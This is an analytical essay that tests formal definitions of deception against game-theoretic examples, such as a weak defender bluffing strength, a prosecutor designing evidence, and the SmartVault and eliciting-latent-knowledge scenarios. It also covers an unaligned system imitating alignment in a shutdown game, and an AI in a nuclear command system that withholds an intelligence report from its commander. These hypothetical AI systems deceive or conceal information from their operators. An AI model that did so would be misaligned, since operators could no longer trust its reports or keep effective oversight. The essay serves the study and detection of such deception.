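Requiring S's policy to produce the false belief would not solve the problem in this case. At a price of 100 the buyer would refuse the violin whatever she learned about the workshop, so by the behavioural test she has no belief about it until the price falls. A successful repair would need to represent what she thinks separately from what she does, which the behavioural test was designed to avoid.

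The definition deliberately requires only that S not believe $\phi$ is true, as with Michael and the bridge. If it required S to believe that $\phi$ is false, the unaligned system in the shutdown game would not count as deceptive. That system knows its type, but because it would help in either case, the behavioural test does not attribute to it any belief about its type.

Starace and colleagues repeat the weak condition in their formal statement, but when they apply it to algorithms they strengthen it to require that a deceptive algorithm would behave differently if $\phi$ were true. The system in the shutdown game does not meet this condition, because it imitates an aligned system perfectly and would behave the same way if it were aligned. A clumsier system that helped less often when unaligned could still meet it. The stronger condition would therefore fail to classify the systems that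 best imitate alignment as deceptive.

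## The weak defender who poses as strong, and whether a target with correct odds can be deceived

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the intention definition with a game about a possible attack. The signaller, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. The target, T, sees this and then either attacks or holds back. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or holding back against a strong S, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T holds back, and another 1 if S takes the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

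Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. A strong S then gets 3 by defending and 0 by retreating, and a weak S gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so both types do best to defend. If S always defends, T does best to hold back when it sees S defend, because that is the right choice nine times out of ten. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium. The honest policy for S is to defend only when it is strong.

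| Policies | Strong S gets | Weak S gets | S expects | T expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S always defends | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| S is honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| S is honest, but T is certain to hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

When S always defends, T does worse because T never attacks a weak S. A theorem in the 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues covers this case. If S affects T's utility only through T's own decision, S has no policy that is better for T than a truthful one.

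### Checking the three conditions

The first condition is that S intentionally causes T's decision. S gets 2.9 by always defending and 2.8 by being honest, so it has a reason not to be honest. If T were certain to hold back, S would get 3 by being honest and would no longer have that reason. This guarantee is needed only when S is weak, because T already holds back when S is honest and strong. By the minimality rule, S therefore intentionally causes T to hold back only when S is weak.

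The other two conditions hold for the same reasons as in the shutdown game. T acts as it would if it saw that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it saw that S was weak. So when S is weak, T falsely believes that S is strong.

S doesn't share this belief, because it would defend whether it observed that it was weak or strong. (Sahbane and colleagues write that S does not believe it is weak. The definition requires that S not believe it is strong, although by the behavioural test S believes neither.) All three conditions hold when S is weak, so S deceives T one time in ten.

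This equilibrium also counts as deception under the incentive definition. Honesty would leave S worse off and would change how often T attacks, and S would have no influence over T if T could see S's type.

### A target with the right odds

T knows S's policy, so it can work out how likely S is to be strong after seeing it defend:

$$\Pr(\text{strong} \mid \text{defend}) = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.9.$$

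This is the probability T started with. It is also correct, because 90% of the signallers T sees defending are strong. If asked whether S was strong, T could accurately answer "probably, but weak ones defend too". S has denied T information worth 0.1 to it on average, but hasn't given it a mistaken belief.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) holds that a target with correct odds can still be deceived. A poker player can know how often her opponent bluffs and still be wrong about a particular hand, because her opponent chose a bet that hid it. Some game theorists would conclude that the weak defender deceives nobody. Sobel reports that Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani take deception to involve false beliefs, which they consider incompatible with ordinary equilibrium analysis, because in equilibrium everyone interprets signals correctly on average. On that view,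 nobody can bluff a player who knows how often her opponent bluffs.

The verdict on the weak S can be justified, since S defends to stop T from learning something that T would act on. But under the intention definition, the verdict depends on treating T as believing that S is strong, when T actually thinks there is a 10% chance that S is weak.

### What all-or-nothing belief gets wrong

The behavioural test checks only whether T acts as it would on seeing that S is strong, not how confident T is. The equilibrium in which S always defends exists whenever the probability of a strong S is at least 0.5, and T holds back throughout that range. With a probability of 0.51, T would be almost completely unsure whether S is strong, but by the test it would still believe that S is.

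On this test, what T believes also depends on the stakes. Suppose that attacking a weak S is worth 10 to T instead of 1. Attacking a defender now gives T 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, and holding back gives it 0.9, so T attacks. T still thinks that S is strong with probability 0.9, but it acts as though it had seen that S was weak, so by this test it believes that S is weak.

This can turn an honest sale into deception. In an invented example, a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year. Insurance costs 2 and is worth 3 to the owner, who knows the odds. She buys it if an agent telephones her, and otherwise doesn't get round to it. The call costs him 0.1. He gains 2 from a sale if there is no fire and loses 98 if there is one, so he expects 1 from a sale, or 0.9 after paying for the call. Not calling, the reference policy, gives him 0. If a sale were guaranteed whenever there is no fire,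 not calling would give him 1.98, which is more than he expects from calling. He therefore counts as intentionally causing her to buy when there is no fire. She acts as she would if she had seen that the house would burn, and she wouldn't have bought if she had seen that it wouldn't. By the test, she falsely believes that her house will burn down and the agent doesn't share this belief, so he counts as deceiving her in 99 years out of 100. This is a false positive, because she knew the correct odds and made a sensible purchase.

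The same test misses deception when the target has more than two choices. Suppose T chooses what share of its army to keep at home. The best share is 1 if S is strong and 0 if S is weak, and T loses the square of its error. With the original 90% chance that S is strong, T keeps 0.9 at home. It wouldn't keep that share if it had seen S's type, so under the test it has no belief about S's type and S can't deceive it about that. Yet if S gets twice the share that stays at home, plus the usual 1 for acting according to type, a weak S still gains by defending, because it gets 1.8 instead of 1. T's knowledge and S's behavior are the same as before, and only the range of T's choices has changed.

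### Comparing with what the target thought before

When belief is graded, T assigns a claim a probability rather than simply believing it or not. A definition must then specify what to compare that probability with. An obvious candidate is T's prior, the probability T assigned before the signal.

Brian Skyrms's *Signals* (2008), a book on how signals evolve and carry information, has a chapter on deception. On the account associated with Skyrms, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. This requires no intention, so it can apply to a firefly. If misleading means moving the receiver's probabilities away from the truth, a weak S that defends doesn't deceive T, because T's probability stays at 0.9.

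The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* illustrates this difficulty with a predator that lures its prey by imitating a mating flash. At first the prey wrongly takes the flash as a sign of a mate. If the prey adapts, and mates and predators both send the flash, the flash no longer favours either explanation. The essay asks whether the imitation is still deceptive once the prey has allowed for it. It reports that Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that it is not, though they agree that it still seems deceptive.

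The attack game can have the same history. Suppose T has so far met only honest signallers and takes any defender to be strong. The first weak S to defend raises T's probability that S is strong from 0.9 to 1, and so deceives T. Once weak signallers always defend and T has learned this, none of them deceives T, even though each escapes an attack just as the first one did.

*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* describes a different objection to Skyrms, from Martínez, who treats the sender and receiver as together forming a channel that carries information from states of the world to actions. On this view, an occasional misleading signal can be excused if the receiver gains overall from listening. The weak S can't be excused this way, because T gets 0.9 from watching S and would also get 0.9 by ignoring S and never attacking.

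Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, also compare the listener with how it would have done on its prior, but they measure the effect in rewards. Write $b^0$ for the listener's prior beliefs, $b^t$ for its beliefs at time $t$ after hearing the speaker, and $r$ for its reward. In a state $s$, its regret is

$$\text{Regret}(s) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^L(b^0)}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^L(b^t)}\big[r(s,a)\big].$$

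A speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The paper's formula subtracts the other way round, which contradicts the accompanying text.) When S is weak and defends, T holds back, as it would have done on its prior, and gets 0 either way, so regret is zero and S is neutral. If a weak S were honest, it would retreat, T would attack and get 1, and regret would be −1, so the definition would class S as altruistic for telling the truth.

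The reward can also be the accuracy of T's beliefs instead of its payoff in the game, and then it matters what T believes about S's policy. If T wrongly assumes that S is honest, its probability that S is weak falls from 0.1 to 0 when a weak S defends. If we score T by the probability it gives to the truth, it has a regret of 0.1, and S is deceptive. If T knows S's policy, the regret is zero, so the definition does not count the same pose as deceptive.

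### Comparing with another message

Sobel compares the beliefs that a message produces with those that a different message would have produced. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for the receiver's probabilities after message $m$. In state $\theta$, the message $m$ is deceptive if there is another message $n$, after which the receiver gives $\theta$ some positive probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

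for some number $p$ less than 1 and some distribution $\rho$ that gives $\theta$ no probability at all. In other words, the beliefs after $m$ are the beliefs after $n$ diluted with something completely wrong. With only two states, this means that the other message would have given the receiver more confidence in the truth.

Here the message is S's choice to defend or retreat. If a weak S retreats, T is sure that it is weak. If it defends, T gives only a 0.1 probability to S being weak. These beliefs put a weight of 0.1 on the truth and 0.9 on error, so $p$ is 0.1 and the weak S deceives T. Sobel would also call the defence damaging, because T would have done better if S had retreated, and a bluff, because S would not have defended if T had known its type. The defence isn't a lie, because defending has no agreed meaning that could be false.

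Sobel gives two reasons for not using the prior as the benchmark. If the receiver's beliefs were less accurate than the prior whatever the sender did, every message would count as deceptive even though none had any influence. The sender would also have no way to avoid deceiving. Under Sobel's definition, the sender always has a message available that doesn't deceive, and a receiver who ignores the messages can't be deceived.

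But Sobel's comparison depends on how T would read a message that S never sends. The attack game has a second equilibrium, in which S always retreats and T attacks anyone who defends. Retreating gives a strong S 2 instead of 1, and a weak S 3 instead of 0. T doesn't attack when S retreats, because 90% of those who retreat are strong. It would attack a defender only if it took defending as a sign of weakness. That belief is strange, but the equilibrium condition allows it because nobody defends. By Sobel's definition, a weak S now deceives T by retreating, because it could have convinced T of its weakness by defending, even though an honest weak S would also retreat.

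The intention definition handles this better. S gets 2.1 by always retreating and would get 1.2 by being honest, because T would attack a strong S. If T were certain not to attack a strong S, honesty would give S 3, but the same guarantee for a weak S would change nothing. So S intends T's decision not to attack only when S is strong, and T's belief is then true. When S is weak, T's belief is false, but S has done nothing to bring about T's decision that it wouldn't have done if it were honest.

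A repaired definition can combine the two approaches by keeping the condition on intention but replacing "T has a false belief" with "T gives the truth a lower probability than it would have given it under S's honest policy". In the first equilibrium, T gives S's weakness a probability of 0.1 instead of 1, so a weak S still deceives it. This remains true when T chooses a share of its army. The insurance agent no longer deceives anyone, because his call doesn't change the owner's estimate of the risk of fire. The seller who cuts the price of a violin without knowing where it came from no longer deceives the buyer either, if the buyer learns nothing about its origin from the price.

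This repair requires knowing T's probabilities and not just its choices. In a toy game, a tester can calculate them with Bayes' rule. With a person or a trained system, a yes-or-no decision shows only which side of some threshold the probability falls on, so she would have to find the probability itself by asking or by offering bets. She would also have to decide how large a drop in probability is enough, since almost any choice of words leaves a listener slightly less sure of something.

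### False beliefs that change no decision

The behavioural test also can't detect a false belief that makes no difference to what the target does. Suppose that T has no army. A weak S enjoys being thought strong, so it puts up a defence, and T believes that S is strong. T would have done nothing no matter what it saw, so under the test it has no belief about S's strength. S can't intentionally cause T's decision either, because there is only one decision T can make. Most people would still say that S deceived T.

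Sobel's definition refers to beliefs directly, so it can cover such cases. In one of Sobel's examples, the receiver has to guess a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of the error. All numbers are equally likely and every sender sends the same message, so the receiver guesses 0.5. After any other message, the receiver would be certain that the number was 0.5 and would make the same guess. If the number is 0.5, sending the usual message is deceptive because another message would have revealed the truth, but the receiver loses nothing by it.

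Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Sobel notes that the United States Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on consumers. A regulator with many complaints and few staff can reasonably ignore beliefs that have no such effect. Ordinary judgements seem to give beliefs more weight. Abdulhai and colleagues had 50 people rate the deceptiveness of dialogues from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with regret about task rewards and regret about the accuracy of beliefs.

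| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The numbers are correlations with the human ratings. Belief regret correlates more strongly than task regret in every scenario. The combined measure correlates most strongly, but its weights come from a regression, so we would expect it to fit at least as well as either part. For nutrition advice, even the combined measure leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

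An idle belief may also affect a later decision. If T raises an army next year, it will still think that S is strong. The modeller can add next year's decision to the model so that the behavioural test detects the belief, but this requires guessing in advance which decisions a belief will affect. A second repair changes the intention condition so that S has to intend T's belief instead of T's decision. This would also bring the definition closer to the traditional account, but the graph would need a variable for T's belief.

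### A judge who knows how the evidence was chosen

The best-known example in economics of influence over a fully rational target is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, and the law requires him to report the result in full. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation shows for certain whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30% of the time.

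He can do better with an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, but also gives it for an innocent one with probability 3/7. After that result, the judge's probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5.$$

She is now indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, while knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her probability of guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.3, the true share of guilty defendants, as it must. The prosecutor gains by making her probability reach the threshold for conviction as often as possible. In the attack game, T's prior already keeps it from attacking, so a signaller only has to avoid giving T a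 reason to change its mind.

Kamenica and Gentzkow don't define deception, and in their model the prosecutor can't distort or conceal what he finds. But under the intention definition, he deceives the judge in 30% of cases if the reference policy is the fully informative investigation. That investigation would bring him 0.3 instead of 0.6. If the judge were certain to convict the innocent defendants whom she now convicts, the fully informative investigation would bring him 0.6 too, so he intentionally causes those convictions. The judge acts as though she had seen that these defendants were guilty. The prosecutor doesn't believe that they are, because he would be content with the same investigation whether he had privately learned that they were guilty or innocent, as long as the judge didn't know that he had learned it.

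The other definitions differ on whether the prosecutor deceives the judge. On Skyrms's account he also deceives her in these cases, because the result lowers her probability of innocence from 0.7 to 0.5 and he benefits. By Abdulhai and colleagues' measure, her regret is 3/7 if the defendant is innocent and −1 if he is guilty. Her regret averages zero over all defendants, and she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as she would with no investigation. Sobel's model assumes a sender who knows the truth and can choose what to say. Once the result is in, the prosecutor can't send any other message, so on a natural extension of Sobel's definition he doesn't deceive her.

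Sobel's answer seems best, because the judge knows how selective the investigation was and hears everything it produced. The prosecutor may owe the defendant a better investigation, but that is a complaint about fairness. The intention definition can give the same answer if the reference policy is "report truthfully whatever the investigation finds", since the prosecutor does exactly that. The judge and the weak S's target both have correct odds, so correct odds alone don't distinguish the prosecutor from the weak S. The difference is that S knows the truth and has an honest action that would reveal it.

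### Bluffing only some of the time

The weak S in the attack game always bluffs. An invented variant, in which S is strong with probability only 0.3, has an equilibrium where a weak S bluffs only sometimes. A strong S always defends, and a weak S defends with probability 3/7, the same figure as the prosecutor's. An S that defends is therefore equally likely to be strong or weak. T always attacks if S retreats and attacks half the time if S defends. A weak S gets 2 × ½ = 1 on average by defending and 1 by retreating, so it has no reason to prefer either option.

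Sobel's definition classifies each bluff by a weak S as deceptive, because T would have been sure that S was weak if S had retreated. Sobel adds that mixed strategies, in which a player randomises like this, typically involve deception in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Even compared with the prior, a bluff makes T's belief less accurate, lowering T's probability that S is weak from 0.7 to 0.5.

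Under the intention definition, however, S does not deceive T. S's policy gives it 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. If it were honest and T's policy stayed the same, it would also get 1.3, because retreating is as good for a weak S as defending. No outcome has to be guaranteed to make honesty as good as S's policy, so the smallest set of outcomes that would do so is empty, and S intends none of T's decisions. The same thing happens whenever a player randomises between bluffing and honesty in equilibrium, since she randomises only if the two are equally good for her. The definition therefore doesn't count the bluffer in a mixed equilibrium as a deceiver, although she is about as clear an example of a calculating deceiver as game theory offers.

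Requiring honesty to become strictly better once the outcomes are guaranteed would solve the problem in this variant, because S would do better by retreating if T were certain to hold back wherever it now holds back from a weak bluffer. But the stricter rule would exempt lies that carry no penalty. If we remove the extra 1 for acting according to type from the original attack game, S gets 2 by always defending and 1.8 by being honest. Honesty would also give 2 if T were certain to hold back from a weak S, but it would not be strictly better, so S would no longer intend T's decision. Ignoring the empty set doesn't work either. Honesty is already as good in the mixed equilibrium, so any single outcome would then satisfy the inequality, and S would intend even outcomes that it doesn't care about.

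## The prediction its operator cannot read, and false beliefs that nobody intended

The weak defender in the attack game profits from T's mistake. In SmartVault, another game from Ward and colleagues' 2022 paper, S gains nothing from T's mistake but still has an incentive to deceive T under their definition. A diamond is equally likely to be in a vault or gone, and only S, an AI, knows which. S can say plainly whether the diamond is there, or it can give the location in coordinates too precise for T, the human operator, to interpret. T then guesses whether the diamond is in the vault, and gets 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. S gets 1 for giving the coordinates and 0 for any plain statement.

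At every equilibrium S gives the coordinates. T learns nothing from them and is right half the time, whatever she guesses.

### Why the two definitions disagree

The incentive definition first compares S's policy with one that is worse for S, such as telling T the truth plainly. T's only best response to that policy is to repeat what S tells her, which would always make her right. Her guesses would change, so S has an incentive to influence them. If T could look into the vault, she would guess correctly whatever S did, so S has an incentive to signal the diamond's location. Finally, T would guess differently if she saw the location, so S has an incentive to deceive her about it.

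Speaking plainly lowers S's utility by 1 only because plain statements earn no utility, not because T guesses better. Ward and colleagues describe the deception as a side effect of S's pursuit of accuracy. They suggest that a later definition could separate such cases from intentional deception by asking whether S has a control incentive. S has no control incentive over T's guess, because changing the guess would never change S's utility.

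For the same reason, S can't deceive T under the intention definition. The graphical criterion requires a path from T's guess to S's utility, and there is none. Even if all of T's guesses were guaranteed, S would still get 0 instead of 1 by speaking plainly.

The other two conditions for deception can still hold. Suppose T always guesses that the diamond is there. She acts as she would if she saw it, and she would guess differently if she saw an empty vault, so under the behavioural test she counts as believing it is there. When the diamond is gone, that belief is false and S doesn't share it. But T thinks the chance is 50% and guesses only because she has to. If she tossed a coin instead, she would count as believing whichever answer the toss gave.

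If ignorance differs from error, as Mahon argues, the incentive definition wrongly classifies this case as deception. T has a legitimate complaint that the system contains her diamond's location but leaves her guessing, but it hasn't led her to believe anything false.

The verdict also depends on the model representing the coordinates as a single option, "accurate prediction", which looks the same to T wherever the diamond is. Suppose S sent one set of coordinates when the diamond is in the vault and another when it isn't. In equilibrium T knows S's policy, so she could tell from the coordinates whether the diamond is in the vault and would always guess right. S would then have no incentive to deceive her. To represent a message that T can't understand, Ward and colleagues had to use one that carries no information.

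### The original vault

The game simplifies a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the original, an AI operates the vault's security equipment. A trained model predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that tampers with the camera could look just as good as one that protects the diamond.

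In the original story, the operator would believe something false rather than be left guessing. Human judgements of the videos also affect which plan the AI chooses, so there is a path from T's judgement to S's objective. The intention definition can therefore count the original story as deception, but not the 2022 game.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter" to the model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The model might represent what is at every position in space, whereas a person thinks in terms like "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the model's representation into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer correctly whenever people can tell from the video what happened, so training on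 such examples might produce either one. But if the AI has tampered with the camera in a way nobody can see, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

An operator who trusts the human simulator forms a false belief, even though the model contains the information to correct it. But training rewarded the reporter for matching labels that people had given to videos, and its answers had no effect on those labels. Taken by itself, the reporter gains nothing from what the operator does with its answer, so under the intention definition it can't deceive her. This false negative is harder to accept than the verdict on the 2022 game because here the operator is sure of something false.

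### A system that is itself mistaken

In an invented variant of the game, S gets 1 for a true plain statement and 0 for a false one. S can't see the diamond, only a sensor reading that is right 90% of the time. S reports the reading, T believes the report, and both are wrong 10% of the time.

S doesn't deceive T under the intention definition. It gains nothing from her guess, and it also shares her mistake, because it acts as it would if it had seen the diamond where the sensor reports it. Even if S did profit from T's decision, it wouldn't be deceiving her, because the definition requires that S not hold the false belief itself.

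Under the incentive definition, S does have an incentive to deceive T. If S always said that the diamond was there, it would get 0.5 instead of 0.9 and T would learn nothing, so S has an incentive to influence her. That influence would disappear if she could see the diamond's location. One time in ten, she acts differently than she would if she saw it. A better sensor would change the verdict only if it were perfect, and S has no policy that would avoid that verdict.

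This false positive arises because the definition requires S to convey the facts, not just what it has observed. Ward and colleagues distinguish an honest agent, which accurately signals its beliefs, from a truthful one, which accurately signals the facts, and acknowledge that they based their definition on truthfulness. One repair is to ask whether S has an incentive to deceive T about the sensor reading. T would make the same guess if she saw the reading herself, so S has no such incentive. But Ward and colleagues point out that a system could then pass a test of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs.

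### A false belief foreseen but not sought

Another invented example keeps the original payments, 1 for coordinates and 0 for plain statements, but the diamond is either in the vault or in the loading bay. T looks up the coordinates on an old floor plan that shows both locations inside the vault, so she always concludes that the diamond is in the vault and is wrong half the time. S knows which plan she uses. It doesn't care whether she misreads the coordinates and would send the same ones if she had the current plan.

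The incentive definition doesn't apply here, because it covers only equilibria, and at an equilibrium T would know that her floor plan was out of date. We can apply the intention definition with T's policy fixed, as Sahbane and colleagues do in their experiments. T has a false belief that S doesn't share, but S gains nothing from her decision, so by this definition it doesn't deceive her. Many people would object. If a colleague sent you directions in a format he knew you would misread, because his employer paid him to use it, you would hardly excuse him just because misleading you wasn't his aim.

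In criminal law, a person directly intends what she aims at, and obliquely (or indirectly) intends a side effect that she knows is virtually certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) illustrates the difference with a case from the Law Commission for England and Wales, in which someone bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance, without wanting the passengers to die but knowing that they almost certainly will. In English law this can be enough for murder. The American Model Penal Code similarly distinguishes acting "purposely" from acting "knowingly". The definition of intention in Ward et al. (2024) covers only direct intent, so by that definition Bob didn't intend to destroy the car near his garage.

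Ashton considers oblique intent especially important for algorithms because a system that pursues one goal without common sense is more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it.

A formal version comes from Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ and directly intends the outcome $\hat{o}$. It obliquely intends a separate outcome $o^*$ if

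$$\Pr(o^* \mid a) > C \quad \text{or} \quad \Pr(o^* \mid a, \hat{o}) > C,$$

where $C$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The alternative on the right deals with long shots. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But they are certain to die if the bomber gets his insurance money, so he obliquely intends their deaths. Neither inequality mentions the agent's utility, which Ashton thinks might make oblique intent easier to test for than direct intent.

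We could change the intention definition so that S deceives T if it directly or obliquely intends her decision and the other two conditions hold. With the old floor plan, S directly intends to get paid, and T is certain to conclude that the diamond is in the vault. Under the changed definition, S deceives her whenever the diamond is in the loading bay, which removes the false negative.

The repair works only for systems that predict what their targets will do. An English jury has to be sure the defendant appreciated that the result was nearly certain. But Ashton notes that model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring reward without learning what they lead to, may involve no explicit predictions.

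### What oblique intent would wrongly condemn

Ashton's formula measures how likely an outcome is after the action, but not whether the action made any difference to it. Ashton mentions the slightly strange result that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. The formula has worse consequences for deception. If T already believes something false and S wishes her good morning, T will almost certainly go on acting on that belief, so S obliquely intends that she does. We can exclude this case by requiring that T would have decided differently under the reference policy, as long as honesty doesn't oblige S to correct her without being asked.

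Large audiences cause another problem. If each of 1,000 readers has an independent 1% chance of misreading a notice, the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. Its author would then obliquely intend that somebody be misled, however carefully she wrote it. To avoid this, a tester would have to apply the threshold to each reader separately.

In the 2022 version of SmartVault, adding oblique intent makes the verdict depend on how T guesses. If she always guesses that the diamond is there, S can be certain of her guess and so deceives her whenever the diamond is gone. If she tosses a coin instead, she knows just as little, but each guess has a probability of only 0.5, which is below any reasonable threshold, so S doesn't deceive her.

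The hardest cases to exclude are those in which every option misleads. A doctor may know that her patient will misunderstand any explanation, and choose the one that will mislead him least. Ashton discusses a similar case, in which a father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injuries but that the fire would kill the child. Smith proposed in 1990 that people should not count as obliquely intending a result that they are acting to avoid. Without an exemption like this, the doctor counts as deceiving her patient whatever she says. But to apply the exemption we need to know her purpose, and Ashton's formula was supposed to work without that kind of information about her goals.

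### Using benefit to separate deception from hallucination

Another approach is to ask who benefits. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), which is not the 2023 survey with the similar title, gives a functional definition with three conditions. A signal is deceptive if

1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain,
2. the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and
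3. the receiver's belief doesn't match the signaller's belief.

The receiver's belief can even be true, as long as it differs from the signaller's. Hallucination is the production of content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. The survey distinguishes it from deception on the grounds that the system gains nothing from the receiver's response.

To see how much depends on benefit, suppose T gives S a tip of 0.1 when she thinks the diamond is in the vault. S gets 1.1 by sending coordinates that she misreads. If it told her the truth in plain words, it would get only the tip, and only when the diamond was in the vault. Even if the tip were guaranteed, S would get only 0.1 by speaking plainly, so the tip isn't its reason for sending the coordinates.

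| Case | Incentive definition | Intention definition | With oblique intent | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T can't read the coordinates | Deception | Not deception | Depends on how T guesses | Not deception |
| S reports a faulty sensor | Deception | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| S knows T will misread the coordinates | No verdict | Not deception | Deception | Not deception |
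| The same, but T tips S | No verdict | Not deception | Deception | Deception |

The survey's conditions correctly classify the faulty sensor, because S and T believe the same thing. They agree with the intention definition on the misread coordinates until T starts tipping S. The tip changes neither what S does nor why, so it seems a poor reason to start calling S deceptive. The survey also counts "potential" and "indirect" gains, and lists continued use of a system as an example of a benefit. On that reading, even the S of the 2022 game would satisfy the benefit condition if its impressive coordinates persuaded T to keep using it, and almost every commercial system would satisfy it too.

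The survey applies a stricter test to hallucinations that happen to benefit the model. A model without access to the relevant literature may invent a citation, which is simply an error. If users like the citation and rate the answer highly, the survey calls the error "incidentally beneficial". It counts as deception only if the model produces such citations more often when they benefit it more, does so consistently in similar contexts, and thereby affects what people believe and do.

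Under this test, T's tip no longer makes S deceptive, because S would send the coordinates without it. The stricter test is therefore close to the behavioural version of intention, which also depends on whether an agent would change its policy if its circumstances changed. Neither test can establish deception from a single answer. Somebody who receives one invented citation can't tell whether the model made a mistake or has learned that it benefits from inventing citations. An auditor would have to vary the benefit and see whether the model invents more citations when the benefit is larger.

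The stricter test also leaves out the signaller's belief. Suppose training on users' approval has made a system interpret unclear camera images as good news. It reports that the diamond is safe more often when that pleases people, but the system itself also acts on the report. The system meets the stricter test for deception but not the condition that its belief differ from T's.

### Harm and remedies

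The main argument for definitions without intent is that T loses her diamond whether or not S wanted to mislead her. Ashton points out that if the law recognised only direct intent, anybody accused of a crime could claim that the harm was a side effect. A developer could make the same excuse for a product. The incentive definition rules out that excuse because it does not depend on what S wanted.

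Methods that prevent only intentional deception would not help the operator in the 2022 game. If training removed S's influence on T, S would still learn to send the coordinates, because it never needed that influence to get its reward. The coordinates would also pass the deception check by Sahbane and colleagues, because they don't count as deception.

The argument for including intent is that error and deception need different remedies. The 2025 survey recommends better data and calibration for hallucinations, and adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance for deception. A developer who used the incentive definition to reject policies during training would reject every policy available to the S with the faulty sensor, including the honest one. That system needs a better sensor. The human simulator needs a different remedy, and in *ARC's first technical report* the Alignment Research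 Center identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A definition can exclude sincere error without referring to intent by comparing how often T is right with how often she would be right if S followed its honest policy. With the faulty sensor, both figures are 90%. In the 2022 game and with the old floor plan, T is right 50% of the time but would be right every time if S spoke plainly. This comparison is better than either original definition for deciding whether to deploy a system, because it measures avoidable harm and doesn't penalise S for what it can't know.

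But the comparison doesn't show which remedy will work. Suppose the developer responds to the floor-plan problem by giving S a reward of 1.02 for a true plain statement, slightly more than the 1 it gets for coordinates. If S is indifferent to what T concludes, it will now always speak plainly. But suppose T gives S an extra 0.1 for good news. When the diamond is in the vault, S will say so plainly and get 1.12. When the diamond is in the loading bay, S would get 1.02 for saying so and 1.1 for sending coordinates that T misreads, so it will send the coordinates. S now sends coordinates only when they mislead T, and this time it is deceiving her under the intention definition as well.

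## The withheld report, and deceiving by silence or by true statements

The AI in SmartVault knows where the diamond is. In another game from their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues describe an AI that keeps a human from learning something the AI doesn't know either. The AI, S, works with a military commander, T, in a nuclear command system. An intelligence report predicts either that another country is about to attack ($V=1$) or that it isn't ($V=-1$). S decides whether T sees the report, but doesn't read it first. T then launches a strike ($D^T=1$) or holds back ($D^T=-1$). She wants to launch only if an attack is coming, while S never wants a launch:

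$$U^S = -D^T, \qquad U^T = V D^T.$$

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the report predicts an attack. If T sees the report, she always makes the right choice, and S gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If she doesn't see it, her best choice is to hold back, which is right with probability 0.7.

| S's policy | T's best response | S expects | T expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the report | Launch only if it predicts an attack | 0.4 | 1 |
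| Deny the report | Never launch | 1 | 0.4 |

So S denies T the report. If the probability of an attack were 0.7, a commander without the report would always launch. S would then reveal the report, because it would get −0.4 by revealing it and −1 by denying it. S's goal is the same in both cases, and whether T is well informed depends only on the probability of an attack.

### Both definitions condemn the AI

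In the equilibrium where S denies the report and T would launch if she saw a prediction of an attack, S would do worse by revealing the report. Revealing it would also change how often T launches, so S has an incentive to influence her decision. If T could see $V$ for herself, nothing S did would affect her choice, so S has an incentive to signal $V$. She would also then launch three times in ten instead of never. S therefore has an incentive to deceive her.

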